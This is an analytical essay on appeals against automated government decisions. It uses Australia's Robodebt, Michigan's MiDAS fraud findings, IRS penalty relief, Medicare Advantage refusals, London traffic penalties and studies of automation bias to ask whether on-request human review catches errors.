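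In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described how the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for it despite barely controlling it, while the people who designed or chose the system escape blame. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Green cites Elish and gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false match from facial recognition software. All three companies behind the software blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the software was wrong 96 percent of the time.

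The investigation seems to have been careless, and Green doesn't think operators should escape all responsibility. But disciplining two officers didn't lower the software's error rate or stop other detectives from using it.

When officials review a decision only if someone asks them to, there may be no official close enough to the decision to blame. The nearest human is then the person who received it, and the agency can say she should have answered the letter.

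### Testing before adoption

Green would keep people involved, but he proposes that an agency justify a high-stakes algorithm in writing before adopting it. He would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how far anyone can trust the algorithm, given the stakes. Trust would depend on published tests of accuracy and fairness, and on access to the code and data.

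| | Trustworthy algorithm | Untrustworthy algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Decision needs little discretion | Mostly or only software | Mostly or only people |
| Decision needs much discretion | Mostly or only people | Only people |

For decisions marked "mostly or only people" in the table, an algorithm may assist the people deciding if research shows that it improves their decisions. The agency would test this first on members of the public in a laboratory, which is cheap, and then on the officials who would use the algorithm. After adoption, it would keep recording how officials use it. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the agency's report. Green bases this requirement on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

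The late-filing penalty belongs in the top left corner of the table, where Green warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse. He and the tax authorities therefore agree about simple penalties, but they would disagree about the computed negligence penalty.

A practical difficulty is that Green's procedure applies only to decisions above some threshold of seriousness. If a program made an error of a few dollars in each payment, each error would look harmless, and an agency could install the program without testing it. The next example shows how much damage a simple calculation can do, although the debts it produced were seldom only a few dollars.

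### Averaged incomes in Australia

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a program compared the yearly income employers reported to the tax office with the income people reported every fortnight to Centrelink, the benefits agency. Staff used to investigate the mismatches and raised about 20,000 debts a year. Without the investigators, the scheme raised that many in a week, according to *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026).

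If a claimant did not supply better evidence, the program divided the yearly income evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a man had no work from July to December and received a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. He found a job in January, stopped claiming, and earned A$2,000 a fortnight until the end of June. He reported everything correctly. Under an invented but typical rule, a claimant can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, then loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that.

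| Each fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit he received | A$600 | A$0 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$600 | A$0 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | A$150 | A$150 |

He earned A$26,000 over 13 fortnights, and spreading it over 26 gives A$1,000 each. At that income he would lose half of A$900, or A$450, from each payment:

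computed debt = 13 × A$450 = A$5,850

He actually owes nothing. (By the same reasoning he could have claimed A$150 a fortnight while working full time, but the program looked only for money he owed.)

The tax office's record and the division are both correct. The error is treating an average as evidence of what he earned in a particular fortnight. That works for someone with steady earnings all year, but the government's own data showed that many people on benefits move in and out of work. By law, the benefit depended on income in each fortnight, so an average alone could not prove a debt. The scheme also reversed the burden of proof, which lay with the agency, by requiring him to show that he owed nothing.

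Robodebt raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people.

### Cases the government lost quietly

Some people appealed their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the independent body that reviewed federal decisions. A tribunal member reviewed each case afresh and could ask what evidence the agency had for each fortnight. If the agency had only the average, the member could set the debt aside or tell the agency to recalculate it from real evidence, such as payslips.

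In about 210 cases, tribunal members ruled against the method itself. Carney was among the first to do so, in 2017, so he has a personal stake in this history. But his account of what followed relies largely on the findings of the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme.

The tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish its reasons. If the government had appealed to the tribunal's second level, the hearing and ruling would have been public, and the government would have found it hard to limit the effect of a loss to one person's case. It did not appeal any of the 210 cases, and the Royal Commission concluded that this was deliberate.

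A rough calculation shows why. The government eventually had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, or about A$2,200 per debt. At that average, accepting 210 defeats cost around A$460,000, while one public defeat would have put the whole A$1.751 billion at risk.

The department had other ways of keeping cases out of view. People could go to the tribunal only after an internal review and a formal decision by the department. Staff delayed or avoided making that decision, so some people could only keep arguing with the department. Public servants had also long dismissed tribunal rulings as inconsistent and applicable only to the facts of each case. In this case, tribunal members had found a fault in the arithmetic used across the whole scheme, but the department kept using that arithmetic.

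These appeals worked for the people who brought them, but the government ignored what they showed about everyone else's debts. Only about one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, so accurate rulings could not have corrected many debts unless the department applied them more widely.

Two women, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, then went to the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. The government cancelled Masterton's debt before the court could rule on the method, and it conceded Amato's case in November 2019. The court declared that Amato's debt had no lawful basis, and the government stopped relying on averages alone, more than three years after the scheme began.

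### The settlements and the reforms

A class action followed. The judge who approved the first settlement, in 2021, called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". The plaintiffs later appealed, arguing that the compensation was inadequate. In 2025 the government agreed to a further settlement that included A$475 million in compensation, and the Federal Court approved it on June 23, 2026. Carney puts the total cost, including repaid and cancelled debts, at A$2.4 billion.

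In July 2023, the Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, an explanation in plain language and access to the algorithms for independent experts. It also recommended that a public body monitor and audit such systems.

Parliament has gone furthest in reforming appeals. A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024 and can publish important rulings without naming the people involved. Its president must tell ministers, agencies and a supervisory council about systemic problems in its cases. An agency told of a problem has three months to report what it has done. The tribunal can also send significant cases to a panel of senior members, whose rulings other members must take into account.

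The government has moved more slowly on the software. It consulted on a framework in November 2024 and promised in July 2026 to develop one, but had said little about enforcement. It also rejected the Royal Commission's proposal to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents, so crucial details of a future scheme might stay hidden. From December 10, 2026, a change to the Privacy Act requires many organisations to disclose that they use computer programs for significant decisions, but not how the programs work.

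Two later failures offer mixed evidence on how well the new arrangements work. In the first, Centrelink's systems assigned earnings to the wrong payment periods, causing at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. After a tribunal ruling in 2024, the department suspended recovery fairly quickly. The new tribunal made this its first systemic referral, but the council decided not to hold an inquiry. Parliament eventually changed the law retrospectively and set up a compensation scheme.

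The other failure was not discovered through the tribunal. From April 2022 the law let officials choose whether to cancel certain jobseekers' payments, but the computer kept cancelling them automatically. The department took ten months to stop the cancellations after it recognised the problem, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan replaced its unemployment insurance software with a system called MiDAS, which began deciding fraud cases automatically in October 2013. It also searched up to six years of old claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

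In a lawsuit against the state's contractors and officials, claimants described how the program worked. It looked for discrepancies between a claim and the employer's records, and sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over a period, much as Robodebt did. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer used. If she did not answer within about ten days, or gave an answer the program treated as unsatisfactory, it could find her guilty of fraud.

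The state set the penalty at four times the overpayment. Someone who had received $1,000 too much would have to return it and pay a $4,000 penalty, a total of $5,000 before interest. The agency's director said she could not lower the penalty herself because it was written into law (Associated Press, 2017).

Fraud needs intent, so this program, like the one behind the IRS's negligence penalties, treated silence as evidence of a state of mind.

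The state later reviewed every fraud case from October 2013 to August 2015 in which the claimant had not appealed. It reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 cases the computer had started and then passed to an investigator (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

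Many of the people in this 85 percent still had to return the overpayment, though not pay the penalty. In most of the reversals, the claimant had received too much money but had not meant to cheat. In others, the employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the worker had not earned them in the weeks when she claimed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, in an interim count, the agency owed a refund in only 13 percent of the reversed cases, partly because it had often collected nothing towards the penalty. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

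### Why people quote 93 percent

The 93 percent that Pasquale and others give comes from an earlier and smaller review. In that review, the agency checked 22,427 automated findings and concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93.5 percent, did not involve fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

| Fraud findings reviewed | Cases | Reversed |
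|---|---|---|
| First batch, computer only | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review, computer only | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review, computer and investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Full review, all cases | 62,784 | 70% |

The last row uses the total of 43,928 reversals in SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*.

The agency has not explained exactly how the first batch fits into the full review. If all 22,427 cases are among the 40,195, the agency reversed about 13,200 of the other 17,768, or roughly 74 percent. The 93 percent rate for the first batch would then be compatible with the 85 percent rate for the full review, and 85 percent would be the better estimate for the program as a whole. The 93 percent rate applies only to the first batch, not to all 40,195 cases.

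The agency's reversal of 44 percent of the findings bears most directly on Green's argument. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), staff had been involved in these cases and had contacted the claimant. Adding an investigator clearly did not make the process reliable.

Human review may still have helped. The reversal rate was 41 points lower when investigators took part than when the computer decided alone. But nobody assigned the cases at random, and investigators may have received different kinds of cases, perhaps with stronger evidence of fraud, so the gap doesn't measure their contribution. The agency was also judging its own earlier work under political pressure, which may have made it more willing to reverse a doubtful finding.

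In Michigan, most of the people wrongly accused of fraud never reached an appeal, and the program kept accusing others. None of the 62,784 cases in the review had gone to appeal. Appeals resolved another 4,955 fraud cases from the same period, but the agency's account does not include the outcomes. That is too little evidence to show that the agency hid or disregarded its defeats, as the Australian government did.

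Outside pressure led to the wider correction. Congressman Sander Levin asked for the first review (Associated Press, 2017), and claimants sued over the automated findings. The state stopped using the program to decide fraud cases and had employees decide them instead (Associated Press, 2017). In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

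### Random audits

The random rechecks that measure an agency's error rate can also uncover systemic errors. If an auditor had properly investigated a random sample of 100 of MiDAS's fraud findings, she would probably have found 85 wrong, give or take seven. She could have done this within weeks of the program's launch.

A small sample is less likely to catch rare faults. Suppose a programming error affects one penalty in 1,000. A sample of 100 has less than a 10 percent chance of including an affected penalty. The auditor would need about 3,000 files for a 95 percent chance. An appeal from someone who has noticed the error could reveal it much sooner.

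The auditor must also test the rule itself. An auditor who checked only whether Robodebt had copied the tax records correctly and divided by 26 would have passed nearly every debt. The audit also needed to examine whether an average could prove a debt at all, which is partly a legal question. For the same reason, the people who wrote the rule should not have the final say on whether the audit is satisfactory. Carney doubts that departments will reliably correct themselves and wants an outside regulator with enforcement powers.

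### Publishing rulings and correcting similar cases

If the tribunal had published its first rulings against averaging, other claimants and their lawyers could have used the same argument, and journalists could have asked why the government was still losing. Australia's new tribunal can publish its rulings but does so sparingly. It had finalised 4,358 social security cases by the end of June 2025 and had published 104 social security rulings by the end of July. Most of the cases probably had no wider importance, but outsiders must trust the tribunal to recognise those that did.

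Publication does not oblige an agency to change anything. A stronger rule would require an agency that loses on a point affecting other people either to appeal in public or to find and correct all similar cases by a deadline. Australia's three-month duty is weaker, because an agency can comply by reporting that it has done very little.

Governments have a long history of obeying a court ruling for the person who won while ignoring it for everyone else. American lawyers call this "nonacquiescence". The Social Security Administration did this in the 1980s when it kept ending people's disability benefits under standards that federal appeals courts had rejected.

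An agency can correct similar cases only if it can find them. Centrelink had not labelled the debts it calculated by averaging. To identify those that had reached the tribunal, staff had to search the files by hand for suspiciously steady fortnightly earnings. A system that records which version of a rule produced each decision would make such cases fairly easy to find. An agency could then recompute the missing-offset penalties automatically, but it would have to reinvestigate each Michigan fraud case, because a corrected formula would not establish whether the claimant had lied.

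### A limit on losses

An agency could also agree in advance to stop using a program if the agency loses too many appeals against the program's decisions. Neither Robodebt nor MiDAS had such a rule. Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, now promises to pause a system "immediately" if it stops meeting the agency's governance requirements, but the agency has not set a number of lost appeals that would trigger a pause.

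Choosing how many successful appeals should stop the system involves a trade-off. Suppose 10 percent of appeals normally succeed, and the agency looks at them in groups of 50. If it stops the system when 10 appeals in a group succeed, chance alone would halt a sound system about once in 40 groups. A limit of 15 would almost never halt a sound system, and it would still stop one that loses half its appeals.

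The overturn rate also depends on who appeals, so reaching the limit for that rate shouldn't by itself be treated as proof that the software is faulty. Reaching it could instead trigger a pause in new decisions and in the collection of existing debts while someone checks a random sample of decisions. A ruling that the method is unlawful should probably trigger the check immediately, even if few people have appealed.

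The agency must also count the cases it gives up before a hearing. Otherwise it could cancel the debt of anyone likely to win, as the government did with Masterton's, and never reach the limit.

A false alarm would delay collecting money that people owe, but the government can usually recover it later, with interest if the law allows. Michigan already delayed collection while a fraud appeal was pending, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017). A general halt would extend the same protection to people who had not appealed. A halt would be harder to justify for a program that stops welfare payments like those in *Goldberg*, because the government can rarely recover what it pays during the halt.

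### What individual cases contributed

Defenders of individual review can point out that tribunal members recognised the fault in Robodebt long before the government admitted it. They did so one case at a time, without special access to the code. The court case that ended the scheme also began with one woman's debt.

The bodies meant to watch the whole system did worse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had strong powers to investigate but left its doubts about the scheme's legality out of its reports. Parliamentary committees did not find the legal flaw. Australia had considerable formal oversight, but it failed for much the same reason as the appeals did, because nobody with the power to stop the scheme wanted to know whether it was legal.

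Green would reply that his procedure applies earlier, before an agency has savings to defend. But Robodebt was politically popular, and an elected body might well have approved it. Its planners also expected it to save billions, and Carney doubts that a government would announce a large savings measure early enough for the public to examine it properly. Carney considers a trial launch more realistic, if ministers accept that the savings may shrink.

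The most useful part of Green's test would have been its requirement for evidence. A trial comparing averaged incomes with payslips for a few hundred past claimants could have exposed the error for very little money. Officials would still have needed to publish the result or give it to someone who could refuse permission.

An audit also does not give the person harmed a hearing. A much better program might be right in 99.5 percent of cases and pass every test, but if it wrongly charges the man in the example A$5,850, its average accuracy does not help him. He needs someone who will look at his payslips and has the power to cancel the debt.

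## Whether people who are wrongly penalised appeal

When review happens only on request, nobody looks at that man's payslips unless he asks. Agencies seldom know how many wrongly penalised people ask, because they count appeals but not wrong decisions. Some of the best figures are for an easier request, in which normally punctual people could ask the IRS to cancel a first penalty.

### Relief that most people never claimed

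For years the IRS has offered penalty relief called First Time Abate to people who file, pay or deposit tax late after three years of doing so on time. They need no excuse, but they generally have to ask. In fiscal 2025 nearly 220,000 taxpayers received it, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate's *A Long-Awaited Taxpayer Win* (2026). Her office estimates that more than 1.5 million would have received it if the IRS had applied it automatically, so only about one in seven eligible taxpayers got it.

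The others often did not know the relief existed, did not understand how to request it, could not get through to the IRS, or had no adviser to request it for them. The Advocate thinks this was especially true of people on low incomes, although she gives no breakdown.

On July 8, 2026, the IRS (2026) announced the Automatic Exemption from Penalty, which is replacing the older relief. The IRS checks the taxpayer's record while it processes her return. If she filed and paid on time in the three previous years, it does not charge the penalty and sends her a notice explaining why. The exemption begins with returns for 2025 and fully replaces the older relief for returns due in 2027 or later. If the IRS processed someone's 2025 return before the exemption started, she gets an ordinary penalty notice and has to request relief. The exemption does not cover accuracy penalties, so it would not help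 the man who owed $52.80 for negligence over his bank interest.

The roughly 1.3 million people who missed out on relief had filed or paid late, and the law allowed the IRS to penalise them. Their case is therefore evidence about unclaimed relief, not about how often wrongly penalised people appeal. Wrongly penalised people might appeal more often, because someone who paid on time knows the bill is wrong, while a late filer may never suspect that relief exists. But someone who paid on time also has to find a cancelled cheque and persuade an official, whereas the late filer only had to ask for something the IRS routinely granted.

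Automatic relief can also use up a person's exemption on a penalty that the IRS might have excused for another reason. Suppose a man files late in 2027 because he is in hospital, and the program exempts him before anyone at the IRS learns why he was late. In 2029 he files late again because he forgot, and he has to pay because he has used up his exemption. If the IRS had excused the first penalty for reasonable cause, he would still have had the exemption for the second. The older relief had the same flaw, but the new program can extend it to people who never contacted the IRS.

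According to the National Taxpayer Advocate, IRS leaders agreed in writing to prevent this and then changed course. The IRS is reasonably worried about staff time, since considering everyone's reasons first would undo much of the saving. The Advocate wants to let taxpayers substitute reasonable cause for the exemption. If the IRS allowed this only when a second penalty arrived, few people would need it. The man would have to prove a hospital stay from two years earlier, which is a nuisance but usually possible.

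### Refused treatments in Medicare

More than half of the people eligible for Medicare, the US health programme mainly for people over 65, belong to private plans called Medicare Advantage. The insurers that run these plans often require doctors to get authorisation before a treatment. A patient whose treatment is refused is in much the same position as a taxpayer with a wrong bill, because the refusal stands unless she or her doctor appeals. However, a refusal is not a penalty, and software does not decide every request.

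In 2024 the insurers decided 52.8 million requests and refused 4.1 million of them in whole or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, or about 470,000. The insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the refusals that were appealed, or about 380,000, which is roughly 9 percent of all refusals.

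KFF gives two possible explanations for the high success rate of appeals. The insurer may have been wrong to refuse, or the doctor may have left out documents and supplied them on appeal. In the second case the insurer's initial refusal was reasonable, though the patient waits just as long.

The trend suggests that there are good cases among the refusals that nobody appeals. In 2019 people appealed only 7.5 percent of refusals, and insurers have reversed more than eight in ten of the appealed refusals every year since. If everyone with a good case had already appealed in 2019, the extra appeals since then should have failed more often. However, insurers also changed which treatments needed authorisation during those years.

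The newest figures do not show how many people appealed, because the federal rule that now makes insurers publish some results requires percentages but not counts. An insurer that reports no successful appeals may have rejected every appeal or received none. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the results of the largest insurers, which in 2025 reversed 67 percent of the Medicare Advantage refusals that people appealed. This figure covers only non-urgent requests, so it does not mean that the rate has fallen from 80.7 percent.

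Many patients don't know that they can appeal, and others give up after the first attempt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026). Amy Smith, a teacher with bile duct cancer, had an insurer that refused several times to pay for a liver transplant. Her husband thought there was nothing left to do. She eventually won with help from a company that uses artificial intelligence to write appeal letters, and received her new liver in May 2026.

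### Traffic penalties in London

The appeal rate for traffic penalties depends heavily on which stage one counts. London's authorities issued 9,462,185 penalty notices in 2024–25 (Moran, *Over 9.4m PCNs now issued in London annually*, 2025). Drivers registered 48,484 appeals with the independent tribunal that year, about one for every 195 penalties, or 0.5 percent (London Tribunals, *Annual Report 2024–2025*, 2025).

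The tribunal's adjudicators decided 43,193 appeals and allowed 19,625, or 45 percent. The authority did not contest 11,105 of the successful appeals, more than half, and often gave no reason. These drivers might have paid penalties that the authority was unwilling to defend if they had given up before appealing to the tribunal.

Drivers who object to a penalty first write to the council, and most never reach a tribunal. Islington Council's *Islington Annual Parking Report 2024/25* records that drivers in the London borough challenged 98,345 of 450,653 penalties in 2024–25, or 22 percent, and that the council cancelled 17,852 as a result. Most drivers stop once the council rejects their challenge. Southend City Council's *Annual parking and enforcement report 2024* records 929 rejected formal challenges but only 54 appeals to the tribunal for England and Wales outside London. The tribunal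 registered 50 of the appeals, and drivers won 24.

The first column of figures below gives the denominator for each appeal rate.

| | Decisions | Share challenged | Share of challenges that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage refusals, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Islington penalties, challenged at the council, 2024–25 | 450,653 | 21.8% | 18.2% |
| London penalties, appealed to the tribunal, 2024–25 | 9,462,185 | 0.5% | 45.4% |

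Smaller places can have even fewer appeals. Dover District Council issued 12,895 penalties in the year to June 2026, and 11 reached the tribunal.

These figures mix computed and human decisions. Cameras catch most drivers in bus lanes, but wardens still write most parking tickets, and London's tribunal does not give the number of penalties for each type.

### What stops people

People have to learn that something has gone wrong before they can appeal. In *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, Pi and Proctor (2025) divide the process into four steps: starting it, finding the right body, collecting evidence, and responding to the decision. They note that this takes time, money and expertise, which people with the least power often lack. Unclear notices make the first step harder, and some notices never arrive.

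A London driver whose post has gone missing can sign a witness statement, which halts enforcement and returns the case to the stage where communication broke down. Authorities referred 5,755 witness statement cases to the tribunal in 2024–25, about one for every eight appeals. Most of these drivers said that the council had never answered their challenge, and London Tribunals reports that some had not followed the procedure, so the figure doesn't show how many notices were lost. The remedy doesn't help drivers who first hear of the penalty from a bailiff and don't know that they can make a statement.

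Others miss the deadline. London allows people 28 days to challenge a formal notice and, if the challenge is rejected, another 28 to appeal. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal, which covers the rest of England and Wales, refused to register 1,367 appeals in 2025–26, one for every 18 it accepted, because they came at the wrong time, from the wrong person or with too little information, according to its *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026). It tells people why, so some can fix the problem and try again.

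Appealing to either tribunal is free, but most drivers give up a discount by going that far. Southend City Council halves the penalty for prompt payment, as councils in England generally do. In London a penalty can be as high as £160, according to GB News' *Drivers left outraged as traffic fines in London peak to record high*. Suppose a driver can settle such a penalty for £80, and will owe the full amount if she fights it to the end and loses:

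- If her time is free, she gains on average only if her chance of winning is above 50 percent. The average London appeal succeeds slightly less often than that.
- If she values the hours she would spend at £45, her chance has to be about 78 percent.

An innocent driver who thinks she has a 70 percent chance of winning would therefore save money by paying, and her payment would look the same as an admission. Many councils keep the discount open while they consider an early challenge, which probably explains some of the gap between Islington's 22 percent and the tribunal's 0.5 percent.

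Some people also fear that appealing will make matters worse. In London this fear is mostly unfounded, because authorities won costs in only 74 cases in a year with more than 43,000 decisions. Doing nothing is riskier, since a driver who neither pays nor challenges the penalty in time generally owes another 50 percent.

Even a well-informed driver may see little point in appealing. According to London Tribunals, when criminals copy a car's number plate, the owner's only evidence is often the reference number of a police report, which neither the council nor the adjudicator can read. Outside London, the Traffic Penalty Tribunal says its adjudicators must apply the law and cannot take mitigating circumstances into account. A driver who stopped illegally because her child was ill has to hope for leniency from the council, so she may not appeal to the tribunal even if she thinks the penalty is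 unfair.

### Acceptance or inability

People who defend these systems usually take a lack of appeals as a sign that people accept the penalties. London Councils, which represents the boroughs, also interprets the results of appeals favourably. By its count, drivers won 49.4 percent of their appeals in 2024–25, down from 54.9 percent the year before. (The tribunal's figures give a slightly lower success rate.) London Councils attributes the fall to boroughs presenting better evidence and handling challenges better at the earlier stages, The Independent reported.

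Appeals rose by 13.6 percent in a year when the number of penalties rose by 13.5 percent, so drivers were about as likely to appeal as before. Edmund King of the AA, a motoring organisation, responded to the rise in appeals by saying he was glad to see "more drivers fighting back".

Most penalties that go unappealed are probably correct. A driver who sees a clear photograph of her car in a bus lane has little reason to appeal. But some innocent drivers also don't appeal, because they take the early-payment discount or miss the deadline, so the two groups can't be told apart from appeal figures alone. That requires rechecking decisions that nobody appealed, preferably a random sample.

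Michigan rechecked the fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reversed 43,928 of them. Even if all 4,955 findings that were appealed had also been wrong, only about 10 percent of the wrongly accused had appealed. For most of those who did not appeal, the lack of an appeal cannot have meant that they were guilty. But Michigan's system was unusually bad at reaching people, and the appeal rate may well be higher for wrongly issued camera fines that arrive by post with a photograph.

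Federal inspectors audited a random sample of Medicare Advantage refusals, whether or not anyone had appealed them, and found that 13 percent of the refused requests met the criteria of the original, government-run Medicare, according to WTOP News' *What to Do When Medicare Advantage Plans Deny Coverage* (2026). The sample came from a single week in June 2019, and the government has since clarified that the plans may not be stricter than original Medicare, so the rate may now be lower.

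In the audit, about seven in eight refusals followed the rules, so one cannot assume that 80.7 percent of all refusals would be reversed if everyone appealed. But if 13 percent of the refusals in 2024 were wrong, that is about 530,000 refusals, and insurers reversed only about 380,000 on appeal. Even if every reversal had corrected a wrong refusal, about 150,000 wrong refusals would have remained. The true number is probably a good deal higher, because in many of the successful appeals the doctor must have supplied missing documents.

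London's published figures include no comparable check, but a council could run one cheaply by having an outsider re-examine 400 penalties that drivers paid without challenging them. If 20 were wrong, the error rate would be about 5 percent, plus or minus two percentage points.

The auditor would have to contact the drivers as well as read the files. Gateshead Council cancelled 15.5 percent of the 35,383 penalties it issued in 2024–25, and the most common recorded reason was that the driver later produced a valid parking ticket that had not been visible in the car. Until the driver produced the ticket, the council's file would have shown only a car without one.

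### Designs that do not wait for a request

Automatic relief works well when the agency already has the facts that justify it. The IRS's own records show whether someone has filed on time for three years, but not whether he was in hospital. Councils could use the same approach for some parking penalties. Where ticket machines record number plates, a program could look for a payment before the council sends the bill, so the driver would not have to produce her ticket.

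In Medicare Advantage, someone has to make the first appeal, but if the insurer rejects it, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid's private plans, which cover people on low incomes, and the insurance marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act have no such rule. In 2025, insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid's private plans and 43 percent in the marketplaces. According to KFF, federal inspectors have suggested that knowing an outsider will see the case next makes insurers look more carefully at a first appeal. This is plausible, but the programmes also serve different patients, which could affect the rates.

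An agency could drop even that requirement for its largest penalties. For the invented tax authority, hearing every case would cost about $12,000 for each extra error corrected. That would be a waste for a $600 penalty but worth paying for one like the £574,422 that HMRC's system charged Peter Marano. The reviewer would still have to contact the person penalised, because she would recognise fewer errors with only the information the software had.

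Suspending collection during an appeal removes the need to pay first, but it usually protects only people who have appealed. An agency could instead wait to collect until it had evidence that the notice had arrived. The agency, rather than the driver, would then have to find out that a letter had gone to an old address. People who wanted to avoid paying would have a reason to ignore their post, so the rule would need a limit, such as allowing collection once the agency had confirmed the address and tried a second way of reaching the person.

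## Whether human reviewers correct the machine's errors

A second letter to a confirmed address may bring in more appeals, but an appeal helps only if the reviewer recognises the mistake. The invented tax authority's reviewers recognised 60 percent of the wrong penalties they saw, but that figure was an assumption. Real reviewers may accept a wrong result because of automation bias, or reject a right one because of a distrust of software that psychologists call *algorithm aversion*.

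Researchers have mostly studied people who receive a program's advice and then decide, as an official does under prior approval, and have rarely studied reviewers who hear appeals against a program's decisions.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Both groups received advice from a decision aid that was sometimes wrong. Among the public, 143 people (9.0 percent) followed wrong advice, compared with 3.9 percent of the cadets. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice.

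The 9 percent figure understates how often members of the public followed wrong advice when they received it, because it is a share of the whole group, including people who received correct advice. If half the group had received wrong advice, for example, 143 of those 796 people, or 18 percent, would have followed it. The cadets' training may explain why they did better, but they were not randomly assigned to West Point, so other differences between the groups could also explain it.

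Automation bias also occurs with newer AI tools, including those for medical diagnosis, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for their decisions, so no single percentage applies to every office.

The largest summary of the evidence, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people working alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, people would gain about five points by using the AI, but would score three or four points below the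 better of the two working alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), by the same researchers, found a similar shortfall of 0.23 and covered mostly older kinds of AI. Combining people and AI improved results where the people were better at the task and worsened them where the AI was better. An agency whose software outperforms its staff may therefore lose accuracy if it lets them change the software's results freely. This is what worries supporters of computing first. Green draws on similar evidence.

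These averages are a poor guide to how human review works in a tax office. The studies varied widely, and the 2026 analysis excluded experiments with rule-based decision aids, so it does not cover software like the IRS's penalty program. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, although this result is exploratory. It suggests a way to divide the work in appeals. For example, a program could recalculate a penalty while the reviewer judges whether the taxpayer's illness excused the delay.

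### Dutch civil servants and American screeners

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested government decisions more directly in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In three Dutch experiments, participants made an imaginary decision about teachers' contracts. They received a prediction about the teachers, along with information that cast doubt on it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had.

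In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's first experiment, 605 people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than from a human expert. The second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result, but participants followed the advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a teacher's ethnic group. The researchers call this *selective adherence*, and it was about as strong when the advice came from a person.

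The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither tendency. It ran shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents, many of them from immigrant families, of fraud. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade.

The comparison with an expert also limits what the experiments show about automation bias, because people who trust an algorithm no more than an expert may still trust both too much.

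All three experiments concerned decisions people made after seeing advice, but selective adherence could do particular harm on appeal. If reviewers are more likely to believe a fraud finding when it concerns an immigrant family, they will leave more errors against such families uncorrected. An agency that published only an average overturn rate would not notice this disparity.

Evidence from real cases is more encouraging. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a program to score calls about possible child abuse, and a screener decides whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the program to show the wrong score for some families, which let researchers compare the scores screeners saw with the correct ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, reports that screeners were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when its score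 was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

The screeners did not know the correct scores, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, which probably helped them notice when a score did not fit. They decided before anyone visited the family, so this too was a form of prior approval. The study shows that experienced staff can resist a faulty program, but not that they caught most of its errors.

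### What an appeal changes

A reviewer on appeal often has more information than the people in these experiments, because the appellant can bring new facts. With those facts, the reviewer can correct the result even if they would have done no better than the machine on the original file.

A reviewer on appeal also knows that somebody thinks the result is wrong. At the invented tax authority, 3 percent of all penalties are wrong, compared with about 13 percent of those that people appeal (3,000 of 22,400). A reviewer on appeal would therefore come across an error in one of every seven or eight files, compared with one in 33 for an official who checked every penalty.

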